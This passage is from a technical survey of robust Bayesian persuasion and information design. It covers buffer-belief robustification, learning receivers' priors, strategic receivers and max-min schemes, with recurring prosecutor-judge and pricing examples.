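3. The new posteriors no longer average to the prior. To correct this, reveal the state completely with some small probability, choosing which states to reveal so that the average is right again.
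4. Replace each announcement of the state with a recommendation of the receiver's best action in that state.

The third step uses the same kind of counterweight as the extra segment in Cummings and colleagues' proof outline. The designer reveals the state with probability at most α/μ_min.

For the lawyer, the buffer belief is a 0.5 probability of guilt for a retrial and certain innocence for acquittal. With α = 0.1, the posterior after a retrial recommendation rises from 0.3 to 0.32, and the judge's margin rises from zero to 0.02. The average posterior is now 2/3 × 0.32, or about 0.213, which is above the prior of 0.2. To correct this, the lawyer reveals with probability 0.0625 that the defendant is innocent, which lowers the retrial rate from 0.667 to 0.625.

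To choose α, the designer needs to know how far the receiver's prior may be from the estimate. Let ε now be the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Li and Lin show that each posterior is then wrong by at most 2ε/μ_min in total, so a weight of α = 2ε/(μ_min · G) provides enough margin. The designer's loss is at most

6ε/(μ_min² · G).

This guarantee is again far too loose in the lawyer's case. If the judge's prior is 0.1995 instead of 0.2, ε is 0.001 and the bound allows a loss of about 0.75, but the lawyer can keep the judge's compliance by giving up only about 0.0015.

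### Actions that are never strictly best

Robustification fails if there is no belief at which the receiver strictly prefers the action the designer wants. Chen and Lin give an example with two equally likely states and two actions. The receiver gets 1 from action 2 in state 2 and nothing otherwise. The designer gets 1 if the receiver takes action 1 in state 1 and nothing otherwise.

In the standard theory, the designer reveals the state. In state 1 the receiver is indifferent and is assumed to take action 1, as the designer prefers, so the designer's expected payoff is 1/2. But action 2 is at least as good for the receiver in every state, so even a receiver with correct beliefs might take it after every signal. The designer's guaranteed payoff is therefore zero under any scheme. Honest advice can't make this receiver strictly prefer action 1, just as the recruiter never strictly prefers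 a long-term contract.

The retrial example shows how special this case is. If a retrial were worth exactly 0.5 to the judge, she could do equally well by tossing a coin between conviction and acquittal, so the retrial would be weakly dominated and she would never strictly prefer it. In the standard theory, the lawyer would still get a retrial 40 percent of the time by producing a posterior of exactly 0.5, but the guaranteed rate would be zero.

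If a retrial were worth 0.51, it would be strictly best at a posterior of 0.5, and the lawyer could get a rate close to 0.41 from a judge whose mistakes were small enough. If a retrial were worth 0.49, the judge would never order one, and the standard theory would also predict a rate of zero. The standard prediction is therefore misleading only when a retrial is worth exactly 0.5.

Persuasion schemes can generally be made robust in the same way. Each action has a largest lead, which is the most its expected payoff to the receiver can exceed that of the best alternative at any belief. If this lead is positive, the action has a buffer belief. If it is negative, a receiver whose mistakes are small enough never takes the action, so the designer can ignore it. The only problem case is a largest lead of exactly zero. This is a coincidence, because adding any constant to the receiver's payoff from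 the action changes the lead by the same amount. This fits the tie-breaking result in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, which holds for all but a negligible set of receiver payoffs.

A small positive margin still gives little protection. With a retrial worth 0.51, the judge's largest possible margin is 0.01. If she may choose any action within 0.01 of the best one, the lawyer can't guarantee any retrials. Some ties are also built into the problem, and no investigation can break them. The judge who considers life imprisonment and the death penalty equivalent is indifferent between them at every belief.

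In markets, the equivalent trouble comes from types whose buyers don't clearly favour any price, which is why Cummings and colleagues require MHR-like distributions.

### Asking the receiver to accept slightly bad advice

Computer scientists often use a different relaxation of obedience. A scheme is ε-persuasive if each recommended action is within ε of the receiver's best one. Dughmi and Xu, who call this property ε-incentive compatibility, replace the usual obedience condition with

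Σ_ω μ(ω) · π(a | ω) · [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω) + ε] ≥ 0.

The condition for an ε-persuasive scheme differs from the condition for a robust scheme only in the sign of the small term. A robust scheme recommends an action that is better than the alternatives by more than the receiver's possible error, whereas an ε-persuasive scheme may recommend an action that is slightly worse than another and works only if the receiver follows the advice anyway.

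Dughmi and Xu use this relaxation for a designer who can draw random samples of the state but doesn't know the prior. Their algorithm mixes the true state in with many random draws, solves the relaxed linear program as if this sample were the prior, and sends the recommendation the solution gives for the true state. The scheme is ε-persuasive, and the designer's payoff is within ε of the classical optimum. The number of samples depends on ε and the number of actions but not on the number of states. With two actions and ε = 0.1, their formula gives tens of millions of samples.

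They also prove that a designer who relies on samples can't insist on exact obedience. In their example, a city wants a commuter to walk to work in all weather. Suppose her utility is 0.01 higher if she drives in the rain and 1 higher if she walks in the sun. If one day in 51 is sunny, she is willing to walk every day, because the gain on sunny days outweighs the loss on rainy ones, but if it always rains, she is never willing to walk.

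Even in the climate with some sun, a ten-day sample contains no sun 82 percent of the time, so the city usually can't tell the two climates apart. To be sure of giving only advice that the commuter should follow, it would have to recommend driving in both. If the commuter loses less by walking in the rain and sun is correspondingly rarer, the city needs a larger sample, and no fixed sample size is enough for every case. The difficulty disappears if the commuter accepts advice that is worse by 0.01, because the city can then recommend walking every day in either climate.

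The example also shows that rare states can make the loss from robustness large even when the designer knows the prior. Suppose the city knows that one day in 51 is sunny, but the commuter may choose any action whose expected payoff is within 0.05 of the best. To guarantee that she walks, the city must raise her probability of sun above about 5.9 percent. It can do this on at most 33 percent of days, whereas in the standard theory it can get her to walk every day. The losses that grow with 1/μ_min and 1/Δ are therefore not just a result of crude proofs, although the exact formulas often overstate them.

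An ε-persuasive scheme can be made robust if the receiver's payoffs satisfy Chen and Lin's conditions and the designer knows the prior. α-robustification with α = ε/(μ_min · Δ) makes the scheme exactly persuasive, and a larger α adds a positive margin. Dughmi and Xu use honest advice for a similar purpose in their proof. When a scheme recommends an action very rarely, a sample contains too few cases to show whether the receiver should follow that recommendation. They replace such recommendations with honest ones, which are right in each state regardless of the sample.

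### The same repair for price menus

*Sellers with Misspecified Models* (Madarász and Prat, 2017) applies a similar repair to a seller (the designer) who chooses a menu of products and prices using a slightly wrong model of the tastes of buyers (the receivers). The menu that is optimal under the model often leaves a buyer indifferent between an expensive product and a cheaper one, so a small error in the model can lead the buyer to choose the cheaper one and cost the seller a lot of profit.

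In this repair, the seller first works out the menu that is optimal under the model. The seller then cuts each product's price by a fixed share τ of the profit it would have earned at the original price. The most profitable products get the largest discounts, which gives buyers an extra reason to choose them.

Suppose the model misjudges a buyer's value for each product by at most ε, and that profits lie between 0 and 1. At the original prices, the buyer can prefer another product to the intended one by at most 2ε. The seller now gives back a share τ of the profit on each product as a discount. If the other product earns d less profit, the discounts favour the intended product by τ · d. The buyer therefore switches only if d is at most 2ε/τ, so the seller loses at most 2ε/τ from switching and at most τ from the discounts. Setting τ = √(2ε) makes the total loss at most 2√(2ε), which goes to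 zero as ε does. With ε = 0.005, the seller gives back 10 percent of the profit on each product and loses at most 0.2.

Like the condition that Cummings and colleagues impose on segments, this repair ignores deviations that do the designer little harm. It also needs no buffer belief, because a seller can pay buyers to prefer the intended product. An information designer has no money to offer and must find a belief at which the receiver already prefers the intended action.

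## What if the market or the receiver's beliefs must be learned?

The repairs described so far assume that the designer knows the true distribution (how much each type of buyer would pay, or how often defendants are guilty) and roughly what the receiver believes. A designer who doesn't know the distribution can use past sales or cases to help estimate it, but a receiver's mistaken beliefs can be inferred only from what the receiver does.

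### Learning the market from samples

In the sample-based model of Cummings and colleagues, the designer starts with m samples of each type, such as the values of m randomly chosen students and m randomly chosen pensioners. The seller may have the same samples or better data, but its beliefs must be at least as accurate as estimates from m samples. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, ε_S is then about 1/√m, or one percentage point with 10,000 samples per type.

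The designer then takes four steps:

1. Build each type's empirical distribution, which gives every sampled value the same probability.
2. Replace it with an MHR-like distribution whose quantiles differ from it by at most ε_S at every price.
3. Solve the linear program for the optimal segmentation as if these replacements were the true distributions.
4. Robustify the result.

The designer needs the replacements because a random sample rarely has a smooth revenue curve. Even if the true distribution of students' values is MHR-like, a few extra high values in the sample can give the curve a second peak, and there might then be no suitable type for robustification to tilt towards. A replacement exists whenever the sample is accurate to within ε_S, because the true distribution qualifies as one.

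The seller's beliefs are within ε_S of the true distribution, which is within ε_S of the sample, which is within ε_S of the replacement. The seller's beliefs are therefore within 3ε_S of the replacement, and under the replacement the seller's price earns within 6ε_S of what the best price would earn. A segmentation made robust to errors of this size does almost as well as any segmentation could if the replacements were the true distributions.

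However, the best segmentation for the replacements might be much worse than the best one for the true distributions, because the true optimum may rely on ties that break the wrong way under the replacements.

The proof therefore uses robustification again. It takes the optimal segmentation for the true distributions, which the designer can't compute, and robustifies that one. Since the replacements are within 2ε_S of the truth, they can play the part of a slightly mistaken seller's beliefs, and the robustified segmentation still performs well under them. The best segmentation for the replacements must be at least as good. Putting the two uses together gives

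value of the designer's segmentation

≥ best value under the replacements − O(ε_I)

≥ best value under the true distributions − O(ε_I).

The robustification in the algorithm gives the first inequality, and the one in the proof gives the second.

### How much data the guarantee requires

Cummings and colleagues conclude that the designer can bring the loss down to any ε with a number of samples that is polynomial in 1/ε, T and log V, where V is the number of possible values. The computing time is polynomial in 1/ε, T and V. The sixth-root relation between ε_I and ε_S determines the exponent. Since ε_S is about m^(−1/2), the designer's loss is about m^(−1/12) · T^(2/3), so the number of samples per type is about

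m ≈ T⁸/ε_I¹².

Halving the loss takes 4,096 (2¹²) times as much data, and doubling the number of types takes 256 times as much. With two types, a loss of 0.1 requires about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ samples of each type, ignoring constants and logarithms. A million samples of each would guarantee only that the loss is at most about 0.5. If the fifth-root relation replaces the sixth-root one, a loss of 0.1 requires about 6 × 10¹¹ samples of each type, still far more than a market is likely to supply.

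The theorem is valuable mainly because it shows that the MHR-like condition removes the need for unlimited data. Under this condition, a fixed number of samples is enough for every market with a given number of types and possible values, however close the optimal segmentation is to a tie. That number barely depends on how fine the price grid is.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of samples a designer needs, so the true number may be far below 10¹⁴. The example of a single type with evenly spread values gives a lower limit. In that example, a belief error of ε can cause buyers a loss of about √ε/2, so a seller whose beliefs are as inaccurate as the model permits can cause a loss of about m^(−1/4)/2. Halving this loss takes 16 times the data, and a loss of 0.1 takes only about 600 samples. The true worst-case requirement is somewhere between these figures.

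The rate in m also depends on the seller's beliefs improving as the designer collects more samples, because extra data for the designer alone doesn't reduce the seller's errors.

### When the designer sees only purchases

An exchange or marketplace often sees whether a buyer accepted a price but not how much more the buyer would have paid. Cummings and colleagues study this in a model where m now counts rounds instead of samples. The designer and the seller don't know the value distributions at the start. In each round, a new buyer arrives, the designer observes the buyer's type and assigns the buyer to a segment, the seller posts a price, and both the designer and the seller see whether the buyer purchases.

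The designer can learn how a price sells only if the seller tries it, and the seller tries prices for its own reasons. For each type and price, the purchases so far give an upper and a lower estimate of the probability of a sale:

share of offers accepted ± √(C/number of offers),

where C depends on how confident the designer wants to be. If 60 of 100 students bought at a price of 2 and C is 1, the estimates are 0.7 and 0.5. No higher price can sell more often than a lower one, so 0.7 is also an upper estimate for a price of 3, even if the seller has never tried it.

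Cummings and colleagues assume that in all but a small fraction of rounds, the seller picks a price whose upper estimate of revenue in the segment is nearly the highest. They call this exploiting. A common learning rule, which always picks the price with the highest upper estimate, exploits in every round. A seller who posts random prices for a short enough initial period and then keeps to prices that aren't clearly inferior also satisfies the assumption. The assumption excludes a seller with good outside data, who would have no reason to test uncertain prices, so the designer would learn nothing about them.

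In each round, the designer looks at all the MHR-like distributions that fit between the upper and lower estimates and picks the ones that promise the highest value for the objective. The designer then computes the optimal segmentation for these optimistic distributions and robustifies it, using an error allowance ε_M that is somewhat larger than ε_S. What happens next falls into one of three cases:

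- The seller's price is far from optimal under the optimistic distributions. An exploiting seller picks this price only if its upper estimate is high, but the optimistic distributions assign it much lower revenue. The upper and lower estimates must therefore be far apart, and the buyer's decision provides useful information.
- The price is nearly optimal under the optimistic distributions, but it really sells much less often than they predict. Both the true probability and the predicted one lie between the estimates, so these must again be far apart.
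- The price is nearly optimal and sells about as often as predicted. The objective is then close to what the optimistic distributions promised, which is at least as much as the true optimum.

So each round in which the seller exploits yields either a good outcome or new information. The informative rounds are limited in number because, for any type and price, the estimates are more than about ε_M apart only until the designer has seen around 1/ε_M² offers. Since a segment mixes several types, a wide average gap might come from a type that appears in only a fraction ε_M of rounds, which adds another factor of 1/ε_M. There are therefore at most about T · V/ε_M³ informative rounds.

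The designer wants these rounds to make up a share of no more than ε_I. Ignoring T and V, this means that 1/ε_M³ should equal ε_I · m. With ε_I at about ε_M^(1/6), the solution is ε_M ≈ m^(−6/19) and

ε_I ≈ m^(−1/19).

This is the average loss per round. Halving it takes 2¹⁹, or about 520,000, times as many rounds. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10¹⁹ rounds even before counting types and prices, so an exchange that runs a billion auctions a day would need 27 million years. The result establishes that the average loss eventually goes to zero, even though the designer controls no prices and the seller has different aims. It also assumes that buyers purchase whenever the price is below their value. A buyer who expects to return might refuse a price today to get a lower one tomorrow.

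### When neither side knows the prior

*Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021) studies a version of the sampling problem in persuasion. A platform recommends videos from a new channel to a stream of users, and neither the platform nor the users know the prior, which is how often the channel's videos are good. The platform sees each video's quality before deciding whether to recommend it, so it gradually learns the prior. It also wants its recommendations to be worth following under the true prior, since users may check them afterwards and stop trusting a platform that misleads them.

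Computer scientists evaluate the designer's learning by regret, the total payoff the designer loses over all periods compared with knowing everything from the start. From here on, T is the number of periods, as in this literature, not the number of types.

Before each period t, the designer in Zu and colleagues' algorithm computes how often each state has occurred so far and considers every prior within a distance of about √(log T/t) of these frequencies. The designer then chooses the best scheme whose recommendations are worth following under all of these priors. Finding this scheme takes a linear program of manageable size, because it is enough to impose this condition at the corners of the set of priors. In the first few periods the set includes every possible prior, so the designer reveals which action is best for the receiver.

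Protecting against a set of priors of radius ε adds at most a constant times ε to the regret in each period. The radius shrinks like 1/√t, and the sum of 1/√t over T periods is about 2√T, so the total regret is of order √(T log T).

The prosecutor's problem shows where the √T comes from. Suppose the true probability of guilt is 0.3 and the prosecutor allows for an estimate that is off by two standard errors. After 10,000 trials, the lowest prior the prosecutor must guard against is about 0.29, so the prosecutor aims for a conviction rate of 0.586 instead of 0.6. By being this cautious, the prosecutor loses about 250 convictions over the 10,000 trials and about ten times as many over a million.

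Zu and colleagues prove that regret of order √T is unavoidable, even if the designer may sometimes give advice that isn't worth following. Their example has three states and five actions. The designer wants the receiver to take either of two actions, each of which is best for the receiver only within a very narrow range of beliefs.

### Finding the receiver's belief from its actions

The designer can learn much faster when the receiver's belief is fixed. Li and Lin consider a designer who knows the true distribution and the receiver's payoffs but not the receiver's prior, which may be wrong. Each action the receiver takes shows on which side of a threshold the prior lies, and the designer can choose the threshold. Counting past states doesn't help, since the receiver's prior need not match their frequencies.

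Suppose the judge's prior is 0.29, which the prosecutor doesn't know. The highest false-report rate she accepts equals her prior odds of guilt, 0.29/0.71 or about 0.408. The prosecutor can find the odds by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If the prosecutor knows only that she acquits without evidence, so that her odds are below 1, the search goes as follows:

| "Guilty" report | False-report rate | Verdict | Range left for the judge's odds |
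|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Acquits | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Convicts | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | Convicts | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.438 | Acquits | 0.375 to 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.406 | Convicts | 0.406 to 0.438 |
| 6 | 0.422 | Acquits | 0.406 to 0.422 |
| 7 | 0.414 | Acquits | 0.406 to 0.414 |

Seven "guilty" reports, which take about 12 trials on average, show that her prior is between 0.289 and 0.293. Estimating the true share of guilty defendants with a standard error of 0.002 would take more than 50,000 trials, and that share would be the wrong number for predicting her decisions.

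The search still leaves a small error, which is enough to ruin an optimal scheme. If the prosecutor used the midpoint of the final range, 0.410, the judge would never convict. If the prosecutor used the lower end, 0.406, she would convict 58.4 percent of defendants, compared with 58.6 percent if the prosecutor knew her prior exactly. With only two actions, the designer only needs to choose the safe end of the range to make the scheme robust. For more actions, Li and Lin use static robustification.

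With more than two states, the designer learns the prior one pair of states at a time, using a signal that appears only in those two states. The receiver's response then depends only on the ratio of the two states' prior probabilities. If the receiver's best action is the same in both states, the designer compares each with a third state where a different action is best, and divides one ratio by the other.

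For receivers who care only about the current period, *Information Design with Unknown Prior* obtains regret of order log T in this way, including when the receiver's prior is the true distribution and the designer doesn't know it. This doesn't contradict the √T lower bound, because in Zu and colleagues' model the receivers don't know the prior either, so their actions contain no information about it. The fast search also uses test schemes that would be bad advice for some receivers, and a platform that must protect its reputation can't use such schemes.

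### Testing from the safe side

Halving the range is wasteful because the prosecutor loses far more when the false-report rate is slightly too high than when it is slightly too low. In the search above, four of the seven "guilty" reports ended in acquittal.

In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) use this asymmetry to learn a different feature of the receiver. The receiver has the correct prior μ but gives new evidence too little weight. When the correct posterior is ν, the receiver acts on the belief α · ν + (1 − α) · μ, and the designer doesn't know α. (Here α measures how strongly the receiver responds to evidence and isn't a tilt weight.) A judge with a prior of 0.3 and an α of 0.8 treats a posterior of 0.5 as 0.46 and acquits. The prosecutor needs a posterior of 0.55 to persuade her, so the highest possible conviction rate is 0.3/0.55, or about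 0.545.

The designer starts with the most cautious scheme and moves towards the threshold in steps of 1/2 in α. When a step goes too far, the designer returns to the last safe point and squares the step size, so the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. After a round with steps of size s, the next round takes at most about 1/s steps of size s², and each safe step loses an amount of order s. The total loss in each round is therefore at most a constant, including the loss from the step that goes too far.

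Since the step size shrinks so quickly, the number of rounds of testing grows only as log log T. For a million trials, six rounds are enough, so the prosecutor sees at most six unexpected acquittals. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can achieve regret of a lower order than log log T, and they extend this method to any finite number of states and actions.

### Receivers who try to mislead

A judge who will face the same prosecutor again may prefer to hide her prior. If she acquits after reports that should convince her, the prosecutor concludes that she is hard to persuade and offers her more accurate investigations from then on.

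Li and Lin reduce this temptation by delaying the consequences of each action. The designer records what the receiver does when a test signal first appears, and then keeps the same scheme for d more periods while ignoring everything the receiver does in them. The receiver's payoff in each period is between 0 and 1, and the receiver discounts the next period by a factor γ below 1, so the gain from a misleading action is at most

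γ^(d+1)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, this is about 0.046 for a delay of 50 periods and about 0.0002 for a delay of 100. The designer has to ignore actions taken during the delay, because otherwise an action near the end of the delay could change the scheme almost immediately.

The receiver may still mislead the designer when doing so barely lowers its payoff. This happens only when the receiver is almost indifferent, which means the threshold is already very close to the receiver's true prior odds, so the resulting error in the estimate is small.

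To learn the prior to within 1/T, the designer needs a number of tests of order log T, each with a delay of order log T/(1 − γ). Robustification then costs an amount of order 1/T in each remaining period, which adds up to no more than a constant. The total regret is of order

log² T/(1 − γ).

The average loss per period is this amount divided by T, so it goes to zero quickly.

The required delay grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and delay has no effect on a fully patient receiver. Li and Lin prove that no other method works either. In their example, the receiver gains 1 by acting in a good state and loses 1 by acting in a bad one, while the designer always wants the receiver to act. As with the judge, the designer can recommend acting in the bad state at a rate up to the receiver's prior odds of the good state.

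These odds correspond to a buyer's value, and the rate of bad advice corresponds to the price. A receiver with high odds can behave in every period as one with lower odds would, and so get the lower rate of bad advice throughout. The designer is then like a seller who doesn't know what a buyer would pay, and repeating the game doesn't help. For some prior, the designer loses at least 1/16 per period on average, so the regret is at least T/16. With γ = 0.9, the same argument shows only that the total loss is at least about 0.56, however long the relationship lasts.

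### Robustness in a long relationship

When the designer knows the receiver's prior, the designer benefits if the receiver is patient. The designer can promise good information later in return for obedience now, and threaten to reveal nothing after any disobedience.

Li and Lin give an example with three states with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The receiver gets 1 for matching the action to the state and 0 otherwise. The designer gets 1 from action 1, 0.5 from action 2 and nothing from action 3. In a single period, the designer can get at most 0.7, and the receiver gets 0.5, the same as with no information.

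With two periods and a fully patient receiver, the designer can do better by always recommending action 1 in the first period, which gives the designer 1 and the receiver 0.2. In the second period, the designer sends more accurate recommendations, which give the designer 0.55 and the receiver 0.8. The designer's average payoff rises to 0.775. A receiver who obeys gets 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and one who disobeys in the first period also gets 1, because the best action without information is worth 0.5 in each period.

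The optimal design again leaves the receiver exactly indifferent, but static robustification may not fix this. Static robustification ensures that the receiver wants to follow each recommendation once it arrives. It doesn't protect the value the receiver expects from future recommendations, which is what makes the receiver obey in the first period. If robustification lowers the value of the second period from 0.8 to 0.79, the receiver no longer accepts the bad advice in the first period.

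This fall can happen because a buffer belief may be less certain than the posterior it replaces. Suppose the prosecutor has promised the judge full information next time, which is worth 1 to the judge. With buffer beliefs of 0.75 for conviction and 0.25 for acquittal, a tilt weight of 0.1 moves the judge's posteriors from 1 and 0 to 0.975 and 0.025. She still follows every recommendation, but the promised information is now worth about 0.976 to her.

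Li and Lin address this with payoff-improving robustification. The designer applies static robustification with a small tilt weight δ, then mixes in full revelation of the state with a weight of order √δ. If the scheme was already within about √δ of full revelation, the designer uses full revelation instead. Otherwise, the scheme gives the receiver less than the full-information payoff by at least order √δ, and the mixing closes a fraction of order √δ of that gap. The receiver therefore gains at least order δ, which is enough to offset any loss from the tilt.

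The designer makes the last period's scheme robust first and works backwards, so that each period's scheme can rely on later schemes that are already robust. The designer then loses an amount of order √δ in every period, instead of δ, and must learn the prior to within about 1/T², instead of 1/T, to keep the total loss small. Each test halves the search range, so the extra precision only doubles the number of tests. The regret is still of order log² T/(1 − γ), even compared with a designer who knows the prior and makes the best use of promises and threats.

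### Receivers with other sources of information

In all these models, the receiver learns about the state only from the designer. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) drops this assumption for a receiver with two actions. In its example, a shopping platform tells customers something about a product's quality, but customers also read reviews on another site. The platform doesn't see the reviews or know how accurate they are. It knows the prior and the customers' payoffs, and it observes the true quality and whether each customer buys.

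The same signal can now lead to different actions, so a single action no longer shows which side of a threshold the receiver is on. Suppose the judge also reads a newspaper, which suggests guilt for 60 percent of guilty defendants and 30 percent of innocent ones. If the newspaper suggests guilt, she convicts when the prosecutor's report alone would put the probability of guilt at 1/3 or more. Otherwise, she convicts only when that probability would be at least 7/11, or about 0.64.

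The prosecutor can make "guilty" reports more convincing by raising the probability of guilt that such a report implies on its own. When that probability reaches 1/3, the judge's conviction rate after a "guilty" report jumps from 0 to 60 percent for guilty defendants and from 0 to 30 percent for innocent ones. At 0.64, both rates jump to 100 percent. The prosecutor can infer from the sizes of the jumps how often the newspaper suggests guilt in each state, and from their positions how convincing a report must be to persuade the judge.

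Vurankaya and Topcu find the jumps with a binary search. Each test must now estimate a frequency to within ε, which takes about 1/ε² observations, and more when some states are rare after the test signal. The final scheme keeps a margin from every estimated threshold. The proof that this margin lowers the sender's payoff only slightly uses the same tilt as *Information Design with Unknown Prior*.

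Over T periods, the designer does best to learn everything to an accuracy of about T^(−1/4). The losses from testing and the later losses are then both of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million periods, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, while √T is 1,000. Vurankaya and Topcu don't know whether adapting the tests along the way could do better. With their method, the time needed to compute the final scheme also grows exponentially with the number of states and private signals.

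## Should the designer optimise for the worst case instead?

A designer who gets only one chance can't learn what the receiver believes. Parakhonyak and Sobolev give the example of a car seller who plans a test drive without knowing what the buyer already thinks of the car. A repair starts from the scheme that would be best with a receiver who makes no mistakes and adds a margin. The designer could instead choose the scheme that does best against the worst receiver it might face, which economists call a max-min design.

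For the prosecutor, both approaches give the same scheme. If the judge's prior may be anything from 0.29 to 0.31, she is hardest to persuade at 0.29, and the repaired scheme is already the best one for persuading her at that prior. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, explains that with two states and two actions, the lowest possible prior is the worst one for the designer under any scheme, so the designer can plan for it. With more states or actions, the two approaches can give different schemes.

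When errors are small, a max-min design can't be much better than a repair. Suppose the receiver may take any action whose expected payoff is within γ of the best. Chen and Lin's repaired scheme guarantees the designer V − γ/(μ_min · Δ), where V is the classical optimum. No scheme can guarantee more than V, because the receiver might make no mistakes. The max-min design therefore improves on the repair by at most γ/(μ_min · Δ), which goes to zero as γ does. When γ is large, so is this bound, and the improvement can be substantial.

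### When the receiver may take any nearly optimal action

Yang and Zhang study the max-min problem for this kind of receiver. In the standard theory, the designer loses nothing by recommending a single action with each signal. Yang and Zhang show that this restriction can halve a max-min designer's payoff.

In their example, the receiver chooses left or right. Left is correct in one state, right is correct in another, and neither action is worth anything in a rare third state. The first two states are equally likely, and both parties get 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. The tolerance γ is 1, so the receiver may take any action whose expected payoff is less than 1 below the best. A receiver who is certain that left is correct chooses left, because right is worse by exactly 1. If she has any doubt, the difference is below 1 and she may choose either.

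If the designer uses three signals to reveal the state, the receiver is correct whenever it matters, and the payoff is almost 1. With only the two signals "left" and "right", at least one must cover two states. The receiver may choose wrongly after that signal, so the guaranteed payoff is below 1/2.

Merging signals causes the loss. In the standard theory, the designer can merge two signals that lead to the same action, because an action that is best after each of them is also best after the merged signal. But merging can enlarge the set of actions the receiver finds acceptable. The receiver may take any action in the rare state, which is harmless until the designer merges that state with one in which the choice matters.

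The example works only if the receiver is so careless that she might give up almost everything she could gain. Suppose the rare state has a probability of 0.01 and the designer splits it evenly between "left" and "right". The recommended action is then better by 0.99, so two signals work as well as three for any γ up to 0.99.

To find the max-min design, Yang and Zhang let each signal specify the best action and the full list of acceptable ones. Merging signals that agree on both never lowers the guaranteed payoff, so a design for a receiver with n actions needs at most n · 2^(n−1) signals. The problem is then a linear program, which is manageable when there are few actions. The upper bound is 4 signals for two actions and 5,120 for ten, but more than 10 million for twenty.

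The problem is also tractable when there are few states. With two states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1. The list of acceptable actions changes only at beliefs where one action's payoff equals another's or differs from it by exactly γ. With twenty actions, there are at most 800 such points, so almost all of the 10 million possible signals describe lists that never occur. For any fixed number of states, the number of signals that matter grows only polynomially with the number of actions.

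When both numbers can grow, Yang and Zhang prove that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. They start from the known hard problem of deciding, given n integers that sum to zero, whether some half of them also sum to zero. They turn this into a persuasion problem with one equally likely state per integer. They choose the payoffs so that the designer can guarantee 1/2 only by producing beliefs that are uniform over half the states, and only if the integers for those states sum to zero. If a belief puts too much probability on one state, the receiver may take an action that gives the designer nothing. If it puts a small positive probability on a state, the receiver may take another action that pushes the designer's payoff below 1/2. Two further actions penalise the designer if the sum is above or below zero.

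They also give an algorithm that comes within any chosen ε of the optimum in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. With ten states, ten actions and ε = 0.1, their formula allows for more than 10^3,700 signals, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee for repaired schemes. In the hard problems, each state has probability 1/n while the tolerance stays fixed, so the guarantee is worthless for large n. When γ is small compared with μ_min · Δ, a designer can add a margin to the ordinary linear program, solve it quickly and give up very little, although recovering that small loss is computationally difficult.

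### Unknown priors

Kosterina studies a designer who always wants the receiver to act but doesn't know the receiver's prior. The state is a number, and the receiver acts if its expected value is at least w*. The designer knows only that the receiver's prior gives each state at least 1 − a times that state's probability under some reference distribution. The remaining probability, a, could be on any states. The designer knows the prior exactly when a = 0 and can guarantee nothing when a = 1, because the receiver might then be certain that the state is below w*.

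With more than two states, the worst prior depends on the scheme. In one of Kosterina's examples, the state is 0, 1 or 2 and w* is 1.6. One possible receiver rules out 0 and thinks 1 and 2 equally likely. Another rules out 1 and thinks 0 and 2 equally likely. Suppose the designer always recommends acting in state 2. The first receiver will follow that recommendation only if the designer also makes it at most two-thirds of the time in state 1. For the second receiver, the limit is one-quarter of the time in state 0, where acting is a worse mistake.

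With a known common prior and a continuous range of states, an optimal scheme recommends acting in every state above some cutoff and in none below it. An unknown prior makes this risky, because the receiver's free probability might be on whichever state makes the recommendation most misleading. Suppose every possible prior puts at least 1 − a on one good state v and the rest anywhere. To persuade all these receivers, the designer can recommend acting in a bad state ω with a probability of at most

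(1 − a)(v − w*) / (a(w* − ω)).

With v = 1, w* = 0.5 and a = 0.8, the limit is 1/4 in state 0, 1/2 in state 0.25 and 1 in state 0.375. It is a hyperbola when plotted against the state. Kosterina proves that the optimal scheme has this shape in general, except that there may be some bad states in which the designer never recommends acting. These tend to be states that the designer considers unlikely, that are far below w*, or that the receiver is known to give substantial probability.

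The designer gives up guaranteed success in moderately bad states for some chance of success in worse ones. Kosterina points out that a judge may then convict some completely innocent defendants who would never be convicted if the prosecutor knew the judge's prior. Knowing less about the receiver's prior always hurts the designer. The receiver is better off facing an ignorant designer than a fully informed one, but a further increase in the designer's ignorance can hurt the receiver too.

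Even here, one recommendation that persuades every possible receiver isn't always best. In the example with two possible receivers, if the designer thinks states 0 and 1 are equally likely and rules out 2, the recommendation above persuades either receiver with probability 11/24. A scheme with one signal aimed at each receiver succeeds with probability 1/2 with either receiver. This advantage disappears if the receiver's prior could also be a mixture of the two, because a receiver with an equal mixture ignores both signals. Kosterina's main model allows enough priors to rule out such schemes.

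### Outside information

A receiver with the right prior can still surprise the designer by learning something from another source. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, consider a designer who has a conjecture about the receiver's other information but doesn't fully trust it. The designer keeps only the schemes with the best worst-case payoff, then picks the one among them that does best if the conjecture is true.

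In their example, a defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanour with probability 1/4 and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. Suppose sentences range from 2 to 10 years. The judge gives the maximum if she thinks a guilty defendant is at least as likely to have committed a felony as a misdemeanour, and a shorter sentence otherwise. The prosecutor wants long sentences and conjectures that the judge will hear no other evidence.

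| Scheme | Average sentence with no other evidence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Classical optimum: report "guilty" for all guilty and half of innocent defendants | 7.5 years | 0 |
| Reveal everything | 3 years | 3 years |
| Reveal innocence, but not which crime a guilty defendant committed | 5 years | 3 years |

The worst case for the classical optimum is a hostile witness who occasionally identifies a felony. If the witness exposes 1 percent of felonies, silence lowers the judge's probability of guilt from 0.667 to 0.666, and she acquits. Dworczak and Pavan's solution is the scheme in the last row, which gives the same guarantee as full disclosure and a better result if no witness appears.

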